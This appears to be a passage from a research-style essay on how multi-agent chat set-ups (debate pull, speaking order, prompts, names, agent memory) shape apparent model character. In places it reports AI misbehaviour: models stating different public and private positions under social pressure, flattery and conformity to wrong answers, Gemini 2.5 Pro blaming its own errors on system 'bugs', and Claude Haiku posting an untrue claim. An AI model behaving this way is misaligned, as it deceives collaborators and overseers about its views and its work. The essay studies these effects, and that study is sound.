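The last measure, contraction, is how much closer the two models end up than their self-play endpoints were:

C_AB = 1 − |m_A|B − m_B|A| / |h_A − h_B|

If A ends at 0 on a line in self-play and B ends at 10, and they end at 2 and 6 when they debate each other, then A has moved 2 of the 10 points toward B and B has moved 4 toward A. The pull is therefore 0.2 on A and 0.4 on B, and A dominates by the difference, 0.2. The distance between them shrinks from 10 to 4, a contraction of 60%.

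Across 17 pairings, the average contraction was 23.6%. It was highest, at 68.0%, for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash finished very slightly further apart than in self-play. The average pull on Claude Haiku was the lowest at 0.266, meaning it typically moved about a quarter of the way towards its partner. Qwen 3.5 followed at 0.357 and GPT-4o mini at 0.442, and Grok 4.1, Gemini Flash and Nemotron were between 0.5 and 0.6. GPT-4.1 nano had the highest average pull at 0.665, or about two thirds of the way.

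The comparison between nano and Haiku is imperfect because nano debated only GPT-4o mini, while the other six models all debated one another. Nano's 0.665 may therefore reflect GPT-4o mini as much as nano. Haiku's figure is an average over five partners. It dominated Nemotron by 0.54, GPT-4o mini by 0.51, Gemini Flash by 0.48 and Grok by 0.26. Its lead over Qwen was only 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.18, which amounts to a draw, although Ko and Geiping say that it dominated every partner. The list of 17 pairs includes Grok and Qwen twice, so it has 16 different pairs. Qwen dominated Grok in both entries, by 0.23 and 0.26, which is a small sign that the measure is repeatable.

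In the debates, each model moved, on average, roughly half the way towards the other. That alone should have brought them close to meeting, but they came only 23.6% closer because they also moved sideways, off the line that joins their self-play endpoints. This sideways movement averaged about 0.82 of the line's length. Ko and Geiping calculate that the ordinary variation in a model's endpoints from topic to topic would produce 0.75 by itself, so debating another model probably caused little of it.

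The results also depend on the order of the calculation. When Ko and Geiping averaged the endpoints over topics before measuring the movement, contraction rose to 44.0%, and in 7 of the 17 pairings the other model became the dominant one. They prefer to measure topic by topic, which is reasonable because it compares debates on the same subject. But an observer who remembers only each model's general manner is doing something closer to averaging first, and could reach a different conclusion about which model led.

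With topic-by-topic measurement, chance variation in the baseline can look like influence. Suppose A normally ends at a certain point and B normally ends 10 steps east of it. On one topic, A's self-play debate happens to end 5 steps north of A's usual place. A then debates B and ends in its usual place, unaffected by B. Measured from the baseline, A has moved 5 steps south, and because B is south-east of the baseline, part of this counts as movement towards B. The formula gives a pull of 25/125, or 0.2. A baseline 5 steps south of A's usual place would also give 0.2, one 5 steps east would give −1, and one 5 steps west would give 0.33. Some of the pull in the study may therefore be due to chance, and some real pull may be hidden, especially for models whose self-play varies a lot. The error can differ between models, so it could also affect the ranking, including Haiku's place as the model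 that moved least.

### Traits that pass from model to model

Ko and Geiping also had a judge model (a language model that scores the messages of others) rate every message for traits such as agreement, flattery and negativity, because a point in a space of 384 dimensions is far from what people mean by character. In self-play, comments on the conversation itself made up about 33% of Claude Haiku's argumentative moves, according to the judge, against 12% for Qwen, the next highest. When other models talked with Haiku, the share of their moves that were such comments was 15 percentage points higher than in their own self-play. No other model raised its partners' share by more than 4 points. Haiku resembles model A in the invented table, with a high speaker effect and a high partner effect on the same trait.

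In a debate about banning mobile phones, Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had broadly agreed when Haiku asked whether they had tested their consensus or were only reinforcing it. Gemini praised this as "a critical metacognitive insight" and also began to discuss the pattern of their discussion. In a debate about school uniforms, the same Gemini model and GPT-4o mini instead began praising each other's dedication and stopped arguing.

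Flattery spread most from Gemini Flash-Lite, Qwen and GPT-4o mini. Grok lowered its partners' agreement scores by 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1, more than any other model did. Most of these effects are modest, but they are probably larger than those people have on one another, if 2% is a fair figure for people. The comparison is rough because Ko and Geiping don't divide the variation the way the social relations model does.

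The judge also found that the models generally agreed more as the debates went on. Between the first turns and the last, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 to 0.69, and rebuttals fell from 16% of moves to 6%. An observer who sees the start of one chat and the end of another will therefore find the models in the second chat more agreeable, whichever models they are.

Ko and Geiping tested only pairs of models, and a channel with several bots may behave differently, as an experiment with groups of seven models in a later section helps to show. They assigned each model a side and checked neutral roles only in self-play, so the pulls between different models all come from arguments that the prompt set up. A model that concedes easily when told to argue against zoos may not do so when planning an event. Most of the models were small and cheap, so larger models may not be as easy to sway,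 and larger versions of Claude may not be as resistant as Haiku. The distances depend on an embedding designed to compare meanings, which registers tone only indirectly. A second embedding gave broadly the same pattern of contraction, but it was designed for the same purpose.

### Whether conduct in company belongs to a model's character

Some behavior appears only when a model has a particular kind of company. For example, Bowman and Fish described copies of Claude drifting into spiritual talk with each other, which Ko and Geiping report happened in more than 90% of Claude Opus 4's conversations with itself. Few users ever see this. In Zhang's *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, the write-up of a weekend's exploration, two copies of the same Claude model received each other's messages as though from a user. Each copy assumed it was the assistant, and what followed depended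 on the version. In one run, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.0 agreed after two exchanges that it was the human and spent the rest of the conversation asking for advice on working from home. Neither copy of Sonnet 4.5 accepted the human role. They agreed to stop talking and then said goodbye dozens of times. Opus 4.6 decided that both speakers were probably AIs and began performing for whoever had set up the experiment.

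One reason to count a model's behavior in company as part of its character is that we do the same with people. We call a man deferential because of how he behaves in front of his boss, even if he is relaxed at home. On this view, a trait is a tendency to respond to certain situations in a certain way, and some situations involve other speakers. In Zhang's runs, the seed message was always the same and each model talked to a copy of itself, so the differences between versions of Claude are hard to attribute to anything but the models, though some could be due to chance because there were few runs.

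Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, provide the best numbers for this view. They had two copies of a model play colleagues who disagreed about a decision, such as when to submit a manuscript. At every turn, each copy stated its position publicly and also privately, in a reply the other would never see. When neither had anything special to gain, each copy's public and private positions almost always matched. The researchers then gave one colleague a reason to stay on good terms with the other, such as a large grant application that depended on it. Under that pressure, the colleague's public and private positions differed in roughly 40% of cases on average. The rate was about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6, 60% to 67% for GPT-5.4 and over 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the pressure, it was zero for all three, so a test that left out the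 pressure would not have revealed a difference that could matter a great deal to anyone who sends one of these models to negotiate.

A low rate doesn't prove that a model resists pressure, because a model that gave in both publicly and privately would also score zero. The same model played both roles in each conversation, so the colleague applying the pressure also differed between models. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat the confidential reply as showing what the model really believes.

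One argument against treating a model's behavior in company as its character is that much of it comes from the situation or the partner. According to Zhang, almost every model eventually falls into a loop of goodbyes, partly because the software asks for a reply to every message and a model can't return nothing. A person who had to answer every goodbye would also sound strange after an hour. Gemini Flash-Lite's reflections on the phone debate depended on Haiku's presence, so calling them part of Gemini's character would credit it with a habit that Haiku brought to the chat. Character in the ordinary sense also lets us predict how someone will behave in company we haven't yet seen, and behavior that depends on one particular partner doesn't help us do that.

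The second argument is right about conduct that depends on a single partner, which the social relations model would treat as a pair effect or as the partner's influence. But it can't exclude company altogether, because no model can be observed without any. Even in an ordinary chat, the user is a partner with a partner effect, and a patient user may well bring out a more patient assistant. Conduct that recurs with many different partners should count as character just as much as conduct that recurs with many different users. How easily partners influence a model can itself be a trait. Haiku moved less than the others on average over five partners, and if that result holds up, it is as much a fact about Haiku as its fondness for commentary.

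Gemini 2.5 Pro kept returning to the idea of a hostile environment over more than a thousand hours in the AI Village, which suggests a stable tendency. But it spent those hours among a slowly changing group of other agents, many of them Claudes, so the sketches from the Village don't show how much of its gloom would remain in different company. Watching for longer wouldn't settle this, because an observer would have to put Gemini with different agents to find out.

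## Speaking order

An observer who put Gemini 2.5 Pro in chats with different agents would still have to decide when it speaks. Two chats can have the same models, topic and instructions and differ only in who goes first. When a model behaves differently because of when it speaks, researchers call the difference an order effect. Observers can easily mistake an order effect for character, because in many chats the order is much the same every time.

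### What a place in the order does to a reply

Suppose a person asks four bots whether their town should close its library. The first bot has only the question to go on, so its reply largely settles what the discussion will be about. If it talks about money, the second bot will be answering a point about money, whether it agrees, disagrees or brings up children instead. The third has two replies to agree with, contrast itself with or copy. By the time the fourth replies, the others have used the obvious arguments, so the easiest useful reply is a summary. An observer might conclude that the first bot is opinionated and the fourth diplomatic. In the five-model debate that ThePrint reported, Claude spoke last and graciously acknowledged everyone, as the last speaker on a human panel tends to do.

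These are position effects, which depend on a speaker's place in the order, whereas a carryover effect depends on who spoke just before. The term "carryover" comes from medical trials in which each patient takes several drugs in turn, and one drug may still be in the blood when the next begins.

Position effects and carryover can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the third bot objects to everything. This may be a position effect, if third speakers generally need something new to say, or carryover, if the second bot made a wild claim that anyone would object to. Replacing the second bot and keeping the third in place would test for carryover. Moving the two together to the start of the order would test for a position effect.

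### How order becomes tied to the model

In a Discord channel without a turn-taking rule, the fastest bot posts first. Small models usually reply quickly, while reasoning models can take much longer because they write out their reasoning before the visible reply. Suppose a fast bot takes between 2 and 6 seconds and a slow one between 5 and 15, with every time in each range equally likely. The slow bot will then post first about once in 80 questions, and an observer could easily decide that the fast bot is more forward. Watching for longer makes this mistake more convincing, because speed is a confounder that persists from one chat to the next.

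A bot that posts last may not have read the replies above its own. If four bots start at the same moment, the slowest one answers without seeing the other three replies, and it seems to ignore everyone when a person reads the channel from top to bottom. If the software instead waits for each reply before it calls the next model, and calls the slow bot last, that bot reads all three replies and may seem the most considerate. A researcher could distinguish these cases with a log like ChapterX's.

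Bots also differ in what prompts them to reply. A bot that answers every message usually responds directly to the person who asked the question, while one that waits for a mention comes in later, often because someone wants its opinion of what another bot said. The first may seem eager and the second thoughtful, even if both run on the same model.

Some researchers try to remove differences in speed. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, ran seven models through a single provider partly for this reason. This avoids differences in server speed between providers, though a large model may still take longer than a small one.

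### Turn-taking rules

Software can also set the speaking order. *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026) describes a program in which language models with invented personalities plan a trip together. The program offers most of the common rules for speaking order.

The simplest speaking order is a fixed list, or round robin, which gives every model the same number of turns. But each model always speaks right after the same other model. With the order A, B, C, D, A always opens and B always follows A, so an observer never sees how B behaves right after C or D.

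A random order breaks that link on average, but a few random draws can be quite uneven. With four models and four chats, each in a new random order, the chance that each model opens exactly once is 24/256, or about 9%. Kikuta also has a "balancing" option, under which everyone speaks once before anyone speaks again. This evens out the number of turns but not who speaks early.

Under a third rule, which Kikuta calls inviting, the current speaker chooses who goes next. Discord bots that wait for a mention work in much the same way. A bot speaks often if others often mention it and seems shy if nobody does, and it replies only after a message addressed to it. Under the facilitating rule, a moderator chooses instead. If the moderator gives the hard questions to the model that seems cleverest and asks the one that seems tactful to close, those choices will keep producing evidence for both impressions.

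Qi, Zhang and Yoon (2026) reject both fixed and random speaking orders in *Agent Sociodrama*, their simulation of relationships within teams of agents, because later speakers see more before they reply. Before anyone speaks in a round, each agent makes a private bid that includes its urgency from 0 to 10, whether it wants to speak publicly, privately or not at all, and a one-sentence summary of what it intends to say. The agents then speak in order of urgency.

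Their objection to random orders is weaker than their objection to fixed ones, since over many rounds each agent should speak late equally often. For comparing characters, the bidding rule may be worse than either, because a model that habitually rates its own messages as urgent will keep going first. The bids could still be useful evidence, since all the agents bid before anyone speaks in that round.

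### Experiments that changed the order

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) changed only the speaking order and kept the models and questions the same. Each debate had three agents, two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The stronger model spoke first in one version and last in the other. The agents discussed 798 difficult multiple-choice questions, each speaking once per round for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. Xu and colleagues tested ten pairings of models.

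The measure of influence covers only questions where the stronger and weaker models had disagreed when asked alone and the group then chose one of their two answers. The group adopted the stronger model's answer in 79.84% of these cases when that model spoke first and in 58.83% when it spoke last. The group also answered slightly more questions correctly when the stronger model went first, 68.78% against 66.43%.

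In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues had the stronger model speak last and gave it a personality in its prompt. Its influence rose by 9.55 percentage points when they told it to be disagreeable and fell by 11.07 when they told it to be agreeable. The 20.62-point gap between the two personalities is almost the same as the 21.01 points the model gained by moving from last to first. An observer who judged a model's assertiveness by how often it got its way could therefore mistake a change in speaking order for a change in personality.

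The study never put the stronger model in the middle place, so its results can't separate the effect of speaking last from that of facing two copies of another model that may already agree. It also tested only two stronger models, both versions of Gemini Flash. The effect shrank as the gap in ability between the models grew. Extrapolating the fitted trend gives a difference of about 29 points for two models of equal ability, but even the closest pair were about eight points apart in average accuracy. Order probably matters most when models are close in ability, and people who compare characters often choose such models.

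Speaking first doesn't always help. Kikuta had three participants, all running on the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, plan a one-day tour by round robin. They held 50 meetings at each of three levels of conflict between their preferences, and each meeting ran three times so that every participant spoke in every position. When their preferences agreed, speaking position made no significant difference. When they conflicted, the group accepted proposals from the second and third speakers significantly more often than proposals from the first. Kikuta suggests that later speakers could make better proposals because they had heard what the others wanted. The first speaker's successful proposals mostly came after it had asked for the others' views. Someone who watched only one meeting might have judged the third speaker the most considerate, although all three ran on the same model.

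Speaking first can also make a model look indiscreet. *CalBench* (2026) tests whether agents can agree on meeting times without revealing more than they need to. First speakers scored 4.71 for private information given away, about a quarter higher than later speakers, who scored 3.78. Their outcomes were otherwise much the same, with an average excess cost of 1.84 for first speakers and 1.86 for later speakers.

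The effect of who speaks first may also wear off. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had language models play a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American, who debated political topics in all six possible orders. Another model scored each statement's attitude from 1 to 7. Order made a significant difference on abortion, climate change and gun violence. All three debaters started out further to the right when the Republican opened and further to the left when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, after ten rounds, attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral debater had opened. Speaking order may therefore mislead someone who reads a whole long chat less than someone who sees a screenshot of its first few messages.

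These results don't support a standard correction for order, because the early speaker gains influence on questions with one right answer, while the late speaker gains information in a negotiation. The studies are also hard to combine. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, reviewed 141 studies of debate between AI agents and concluded that the field had settled on a narrow set of designs by convention, without comparing them systematically. They warn that any debate involves roughly a dozen interacting design decisions, so comparisons between studies are unreliable when researchers don't report those decisions.

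### Conformity to earlier speakers

A later speaker can simply repeat the answer that everyone before it gave. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduces BenchForm, which tests for this with 3,299 multiple-choice questions. A model answers each question alone, then again after six other agents have all given the same wrong answer. Its conformity rate is the share of the questions it got right alone that it gets wrong after seeing the others' answers.

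The rate was 10.0% for Llama 3.1 405B, 14.7% for Llama 3 70B, 24.4% for GPT-4o, 28.9% for Qwen2 72B, 39.7% for Gemma 2 27B and 95.3% for the small Qwen2 7B. All of these models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones, but it suggests that speaking late affects some models much more than others. A bot that always posts first has nobody to conform to, so if Qwen2 7B had the fastest server in a channel and opened every conversation, it might well seem the most independent model there.

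In another version of Weng and colleagues' test, the six agents gave wrong answers for several rounds and then the right one in the last. On average, the five largest models got wrong 47.2% of the questions that they had answered correctly alone, apparently because they had come to distrust the group. Carryover can therefore come from a speaker's whole record in the conversation as well as from its latest message. When only three of the six agents agreed, instead of all six, Llama 3 70B's rate of such errors fell from 69.9% to 32.6%.

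Asking a model whether it conformed doesn't help much. Weng and colleagues selected cases in which a model had changed its answer to follow, or to reject, the group's answer. Llama 3 70B reported that the others had influenced it in 160 of 254 such cases, and Qwen2 72B in only 7 of 260.

BenchForm always places the tested model last, so it can't show how the same model would behave if it spoke second or third. It's also unusual for a model to face six agents who all agree. A model may change its answer merely because someone asks again, and the conformity rate doesn't subtract these changes. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) varied the conditions to look for the causes of conformity. They found that it depended mainly on how confident a model was in itself relative to its peers, and that how the experimenters presented the peers' answers also mattered a great deal.

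### Four orders for four models

A researcher can remove much of the effect of order by running several chats with different orders. Four models, A, B, C and D, can speak in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, but a set of four can balance both position and immediate neighbours:

| Chat | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
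| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each model speaks once in every position. Each of the twelve ordered pairs of neighbours, such as A then B and B then A, also occurs once. Rotating the list (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) would balance the positions too, but B would follow A in three of the four chats and never follow C or D. Three models can't have both kinds of balance in three orders, so Kikuta's rotation balanced positions but not neighbours. Bandaru and colleagues balanced both by running all six orders.

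Suppose the four models have identical characters and each comments on the conversation in 20% of its messages. Suppose also that speaking last adds 10 percentage points, because last speakers summarise, and that speaking just after A adds 8, because A says provocative things. In the fixed order ABCD, the models score 20, 28, 20 and 30, so D looks the most reflective. Averaged over the four balanced orders, each model gains 2.5 points from speaking last once. B, C and D each gain another 2 points from following A once, so they average 24.5, while A averages 22.5.

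Model A averages only 22.5 because it can't follow itself. The false gap has fallen from 10 points to 2. Because every pair of neighbours occurs, the researcher can also estimate how much following A adds and correct for it.

Most chats last longer than one round, and repeating the same order in every round breaks the balance. In chat 1, C ends the first round and A begins the second, so A speaks straight after C. In the same way, the other chats add B after D, C after A, and D after B. After ten rounds, each of these four pairs has occurred 19 times and each of the other eight pairs 10 times, so nearly half of A's turns come straight after C's.

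Twelve chats of two rounds each would restore the balance. The researcher uses each order in the table for the first round of three chats. In the second round, one of these chats repeats the same order, one uses the next order in the table and one uses the previous order, with chat 1 coming after chat 4. Every pair of neighbours then occurs seven times, six times within rounds and once between the last speaker of the first round and the first speaker of the second.

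This scheme needs software that holds a fast bot's reply until its turn, and it balances only which model speaks immediately before each one. Running 24 chats allows every order to be used once, which also balances who spoke earlier in the round. Under either plan, models may still react differently to position. If speaking last increases one model's compliance much more than another's, that difference stays in the averages, and it is arguably part of the models' characters.

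### Writing before reading

Alternatively, every model can write before reading the others' replies. The software sends each model the same context, waits for all the replies and posts them together, so no model goes first and speed no longer matters. But the round then amounts to separate chats, and it loses much of what people set up shared chats to watch, such as which models take up another's idea, object or change their minds.

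Even when models reply independently, they read one another's replies in some order, because the software has to list them. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), agents answered reasoning problems independently, read the others' answers and then answered again. Placing the correct answers at the end of the list raised accuracy by 22.8% for the small model Qwen2.5-3B on two kinds of problem, and by 3.2% to 4.0% for GPT-4o mini.

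The last answer in the list had the advantage in Zhang and colleagues' study, whereas the first speaker had it in the debates that Xu and colleagues ran. This is probably because Xu's first speaker could influence what the others wrote, while Zhang and colleagues rearranged existing answers. Shuffling the list separately for each reader would stop one model from always benefiting.

Answering before seeing other models' answers may also make models harder to sway. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, answer 50 opinion questions independently and then debate them. Models' final choices matched their initial ones in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the mix of models. Most of the models in BenchForm were far less steady, but the comparison is rough because Qian used newer models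 and questions without right answers. Qian also didn't test debates without the initial independent answers. If answering first does make models stick to their choices, a simultaneous start could hide how easily some of them would otherwise conform.

A researcher can get some of the benefits of both methods by asking each model for a private reply first, then running the chat in a balanced order without showing the models their private replies. The difference between a model's private and public replies gives an estimate of how much the earlier speakers changed what it wrote. Xu and colleagues did a simple version of this when they measured influence against the answer each model gave alone. Open-ended questions require several private replies from each model, because a model rarely writes the same reply twice, even when alone.

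## Different instructions, names and memories

Balancing the speaking order gives every model the same places in the conversation, but it doesn't make their other inputs the same. In a typical Discord channel, different people set up the bots and choose their instructions, names and settings. An observer can see the names but not the instructions or settings. Besides the model, seven things often differ between two bots, and observers can mistake the effects of any of them for the model's character.

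| What differs | For example | What an observer might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | One bot's instructions ask for short replies | It is curt |
| Display name | One bot has the name "Professor", another "Buddy" | One is pompous, the other chummy |
| Message format | One bot continues a transcript, another answers as an assistant | The assistant is eager to please |
| Length of history | One bot sees the last 20 messages, another the last 400 | The first is inattentive |
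| Temperature | One bot runs at 0.3, another at 1.0 | The first is steady, the second erratic |
| Tools | Only one bot can search the web | The other is vague, or makes things up |
| Memory | Only one bot keeps notes from earlier sessions | It is loyal, or holds grudges |

Bots may run at different temperatures even if their operators never change the setting, because the makers' defaults differ. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the defaults for models it tested as 1.0 for the GPT models, 0.7 for Llama 3, 0.5 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model from the first section that opens its reply with "Sure" 60% of the time at temperature 1 would do so about 91% of the time at 0.3, and two runs would start with the same word 83% of the time instead of 46%. An observer could take the bot at 0.3 for a calm character and the one at 1.0 for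 a moody one, although both had the same score for every word.

The effects of a short message history take longer to appear. If eight participants each post once a round, a bot that sees only the last 20 messages can no longer see the opening question midway through the third round. After that, its replies may start to miss the point.

Some differences are hidden from the operator too. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noticed that GPT-5 seemed to receive the current date even when he called it directly through OpenAI's programming interface. He suspected that it had its own system prompt, separate from any the developer supplies. If he was right, two bots whose owners gave them identical prompts could still have different instructions.

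### Notes that an agent writes to itself

Memory differs from the other settings because the model writes it. In May, AI Digest (2026) gave the agents in the AI Village the goal of improving their memories and explained to them how memory works there. An agent takes up to about 40 actions per session, then the software prompts it to consolidate its notes and start a new session, which begins with those notes. An agent that writes down a guess as a fact will read it as a fact in every later session.

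Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes filled up with reports of faults in its computer. Kozobarich and Horwitz, the two long-term viewers of the Village, describe a week in which it led the other agents in a debugging session that "documented" 26 bugs. AI Digest's human editors say in *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* that most of its bugs were its own mistakes. It tended to click in the wrong place or fill in a field incorrectly, then blame the system. They add that its terminal did have a real problem at one point. Once its notes contained a list of faults, a new failed click looked like another one.

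Saved notes alone can lead two copies of the same AI model to explain failures differently. Suppose an agent's file starts with two notes, one in which it blamed the interface for a failed click and one in which it blamed itself. Each time a click fails, the agent picks one of its notes at random, accepts that explanation and adds another note of the same kind. After nine failures, the number of new notes in which it blames the interface is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. If two copies start with this file and each has nine failures, their counts will differ by five or more 30% of the time.

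The habit also becomes harder to change. A copy that has blamed the interface all nine times has ten such notes out of eleven, so it has a 91% chance of blaming the interface for the next failure. If a staff member tells it that the interface is fine, and it writes that down, the chance falls only to 83%. Real agents don't pick their notes at random, and they rewrite their files as well as add to them. But this calculation shows why watching an agent for months isn't enough to establish its character. One copy would consistently seem paranoid and its twin self-critical, even though both are the same model.

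Repetition can also reinforce itself within a session. According to AI Digest's profile of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model would post nearly identical messages about waiting, sometimes hundreds of times. In one message quoted there, it noticed the loop but stayed in it: "The only way out is to act, not talk. I will wait."

Corrections did reach Gemini's notes. When Adam Binksmith, who directs the Village, explained that the problems were mainly user error, Gemini recorded the event in its memory as "The Great Misinterpretation" and dismissed its catalogue of failures as flawed constructs that came from its own mistakes. According to Kozobarich and Horwitz, it nevertheless wrote to the help desk about "game-breaking bugs" on the last day of a later chess tournament. Gemini also gave up its belief in a hostile environment. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that, after the other agents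 stepped in that June, Gemini ran some basic network tests, found that they contradicted its theory and formally retracted it. According to AI Village, the other agents needed nine minutes.

Gemini gave up the belief in nine minutes, so it is unlikely to be a fixed feature of the model, and Gemini's notes probably did a lot to sustain it. But the belief had come back after earlier corrections, and other agents that keep notes the same way did not become known for it. Gemini may be unusually inclined to write this kind of note, which would be a trait. Swapping notes between models would help separate the two explanations. If Claude began to suspect sabotage after a week with Gemini's notes, and Gemini stopped after a week with Claude's, the notes would be the better explanation.

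Notes can also lead an agent to mistake another agent's past for its own. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a post about a day in the Village, describes the Claude models there as bad at telling one another apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 published a post about being new to the Village on Day 238. This was untrue, and seems to have come from Claude Opus 4.5's introduction of itself. If the notes say that "Claude" did something, the models can't always work out which Claude it was. A reader who didn't know this might well call Haiku dishonest.

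### One product, different answers

A bot may change from one week to the next even if its operator changes nothing. Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) tested this in *Toward Agentic Governance*, using about 71,000 pairs of messages from Reddit and Moltbook, a discussion site organised by topic. Each pair was a post and a reply challenging it. The models had to write the original poster's answer or decline to answer. The researchers recorded how often the models declined, and examined four choices that go into any deployed agent: the model version, whether its maker has released its weights (the numbers that make up the model), the provider, and the system prompt.

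Zhang and colleagues give an example from Claude Code, where a user who asks for "opus" without a version number gets whichever version is current. In their test, this default selected Opus 4.6, which declined challenges from a Reddit forum about building computers 32% of the time. Opus 4.7, requested by its exact name, declined them 7% of the time. They attribute about 2.5 percentage points of the 25-point gap to the version, 12.5 to the software around the model and 10 to Claude Code's default system prompt.

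That division rests on 40 records per group, each with a margin of about 15 points either way, and the researchers treat it as a diagnosis rather than three separate findings. It also fits badly with their finding that Opus 4.7 declined 7% of the time in Claude Code and 8% when they called it directly, so the software made no visible difference. The gap between the versions also disappeared on Moltbook.

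There was more data comparing challenges that the model could and could not read. In Claude Code, Opus 4.7 declined to answer 51.3% of the challenges it could read, but 20.0% when the prompt said only that somebody had replied, without giving the text. When called directly, it declined 40.5% of the challenges it could read and 35.4% of those it could not. The model would therefore seem to shy away from criticism in Claude Code, but hardly at all when called directly.

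Zhang and colleagues found that all the closed models declined more often when they could read the challenge, while the open ones declined less often or about as often. They link this difference to the release of the weights. But their open models had 7 to 20 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) and the closed ones probably had more than 200 billion, so size could explain the difference equally well.

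The name of the community in the prompt had a larger effect than most of these choices. With the same posts and challenges, Opus 4.7 declined 42.7% of the time when the prompt placed the exchange in Moltbook's forum on AI, and 97.7% when it named Reddit's forum for shower thoughts. The prompt asked how a typical user there would respond, so some of this difference comes from the model following its instructions. Operators of shared chats often do something similar when they put the channel's name or topic in a bot's prompt. The same model may argue more when its prompt mentions a debating club than when it mentions a support group.

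Direct orders had the strongest effect. With no policy in its prompt, Opus 4.7 declined 51.5% of challenges. It declined 93.5% when the policy was to decline and none when the policy was to reply. When a prompt directly addresses a behavior, that behavior mostly reflects the prompt.

### Seven models and a two-line prompt

El Kandoussi gave every agent the same two-line system prompt, apart from the names. One line gave the agent a name, such as Agent-A, and told it that it was in a group chat, and the other listed the other agents. The seven open-weight models were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout from Meta, GPT-OSS 120B and 20B from OpenAI, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B. In most runs they had to plan a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000 and three months to build it. El Kandoussi also included an eighth participant, a version of DeepSeek R1, that was meant to fail. The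 provider had withdrawn it, so every call to it produced an error notice, which the software posted to the group.

The experiment comprised 208 runs and 13,786 messages under twelve conditions. Besides the baseline, one condition used copies of a single model, one used the models' real names, one shuffled the speaking order and one had each model work alone. Three conditions removed part or all of the prompt. The other four used an English brief, a brief for an open-air festival, a higher temperature and 20 rounds. The whole project cost about $300.

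Two judge models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked each message for five traits:

- a short message with no real content, such as "Got it."
- a comment on the conversation itself
- leading, meaning that the agent gives a task to another agent by name
- naming at least two specific technologies
- agreeing with another agent by name

A trait counted only if both judges saw it. The rates of the five traits make up an agent's profile, and El Kandoussi compared profiles by their cosine similarity:

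cos(u, v) = Σ u_k v_k / (√Σ u_k² × √Σ v_k²)

Here u_k and v_k are the two agents' rates for trait k. The result is 1 if the two profiles have the same proportions and 0 if they have no trait in common. It ignores the overall amount of behaviour, so an agent that leads in 10% of its messages and agrees in 20% has a similarity of 1 with an agent that leads in 20% and agrees in 40%, although most observers would call the second one more sociable.

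| Condition | Runs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, neutral names | 21 | 0.56 |
| The same, without the list of other agents | 15 | 0.56 |
| The same, without the agent's own name | 15 | 0.68 |
| Different models, real names | 21 | 0.77 |
| Eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 0.85 |
| Different models, empty prompt | 15 | 0.89 |

The gap between 0.56 for the mixed groups and 0.85 for the copies is El Kandoussi's strongest result, and it is good evidence that different models behave differently under the same instructions. The comparison is imperfect because the copies had no failing participant posting error notices. The copies also all ran on Llama, and another model's copies might resemble each other more or less. Even the eight copies, which had the same prompt, didn't have identical profiles, so some of the variety in the mixed groups must also come from chance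 and from each agent's place in the conversation.

The rest of the table gives reason to doubt conclusions about character drawn from a single set-up. With an empty prompt, the different models were at least as alike as the copies of Llama. Adding two bland lines about a group chat brought out most of the differences. Without any sign that they are in a group, models may simply write project plans, which tend to look alike.

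Real names also made the models more alike. All the models mentioned more technologies, and they led and agreed less. El Kandoussi points out that a name such as GPT-OSS 120B reveals the maker, family and size together, so he can't tell from his design which of these mattered. Bots on Discord usually have their real names, so observers there may see weaker differences between models than they would with neutral names.

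He included the shuffled speaking order as a check on his results, but the only number he gives for it is the count of references to the failed model, not a similarity figure. There were 3.5 of these references per run with a shuffled order, against 13 in all 21 baseline runs. If changing the order can affect that count so much, the missing similarity figure matters.

A technical fault could also be mistaken for a reserved personality. Kimi K2 had intermittent errors at the provider and posted 124 messages in the baseline instead of the expected 231 or so. It also stood out for short, empty messages and comments on the conversation, but leaving it out changed the main result very little, from 0.56 against 0.85 to 0.55 against 0.85.

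### Whether the profiles come from the group

El Kandoussi goes further and claims that the profiles arise from the models' interaction and are not defaults of the individual models. As evidence, he reports that when each model worked alone, only 4.2% of messages showed any of the five traits, compared with 64.3% in the groups, and four of the traits disappeared.

But most of this follows from the definitions. An agent with no colleagues can't assign a task to a named colleague, agree with one, or answer one with "Got it.", and it has very little conversation to comment on. People don't interrupt anyone when they are alone either, but some are still more inclined to interrupt than others.

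Naming technologies is the exception, since an agent can do that alone, and its rate fell from 39% to 4%. So being in a group does seem to change what the models write, at least in how much technical detail they include. El Kandoussi's main result counts against his own claim about whether the models differ before they meet. If interaction alone produced the profiles, eight copies of Llama should have become as different from one another as seven different models did, and they did not. A better test would show every model the same prepared group messages and count how often each one leads or agrees in its next reply.

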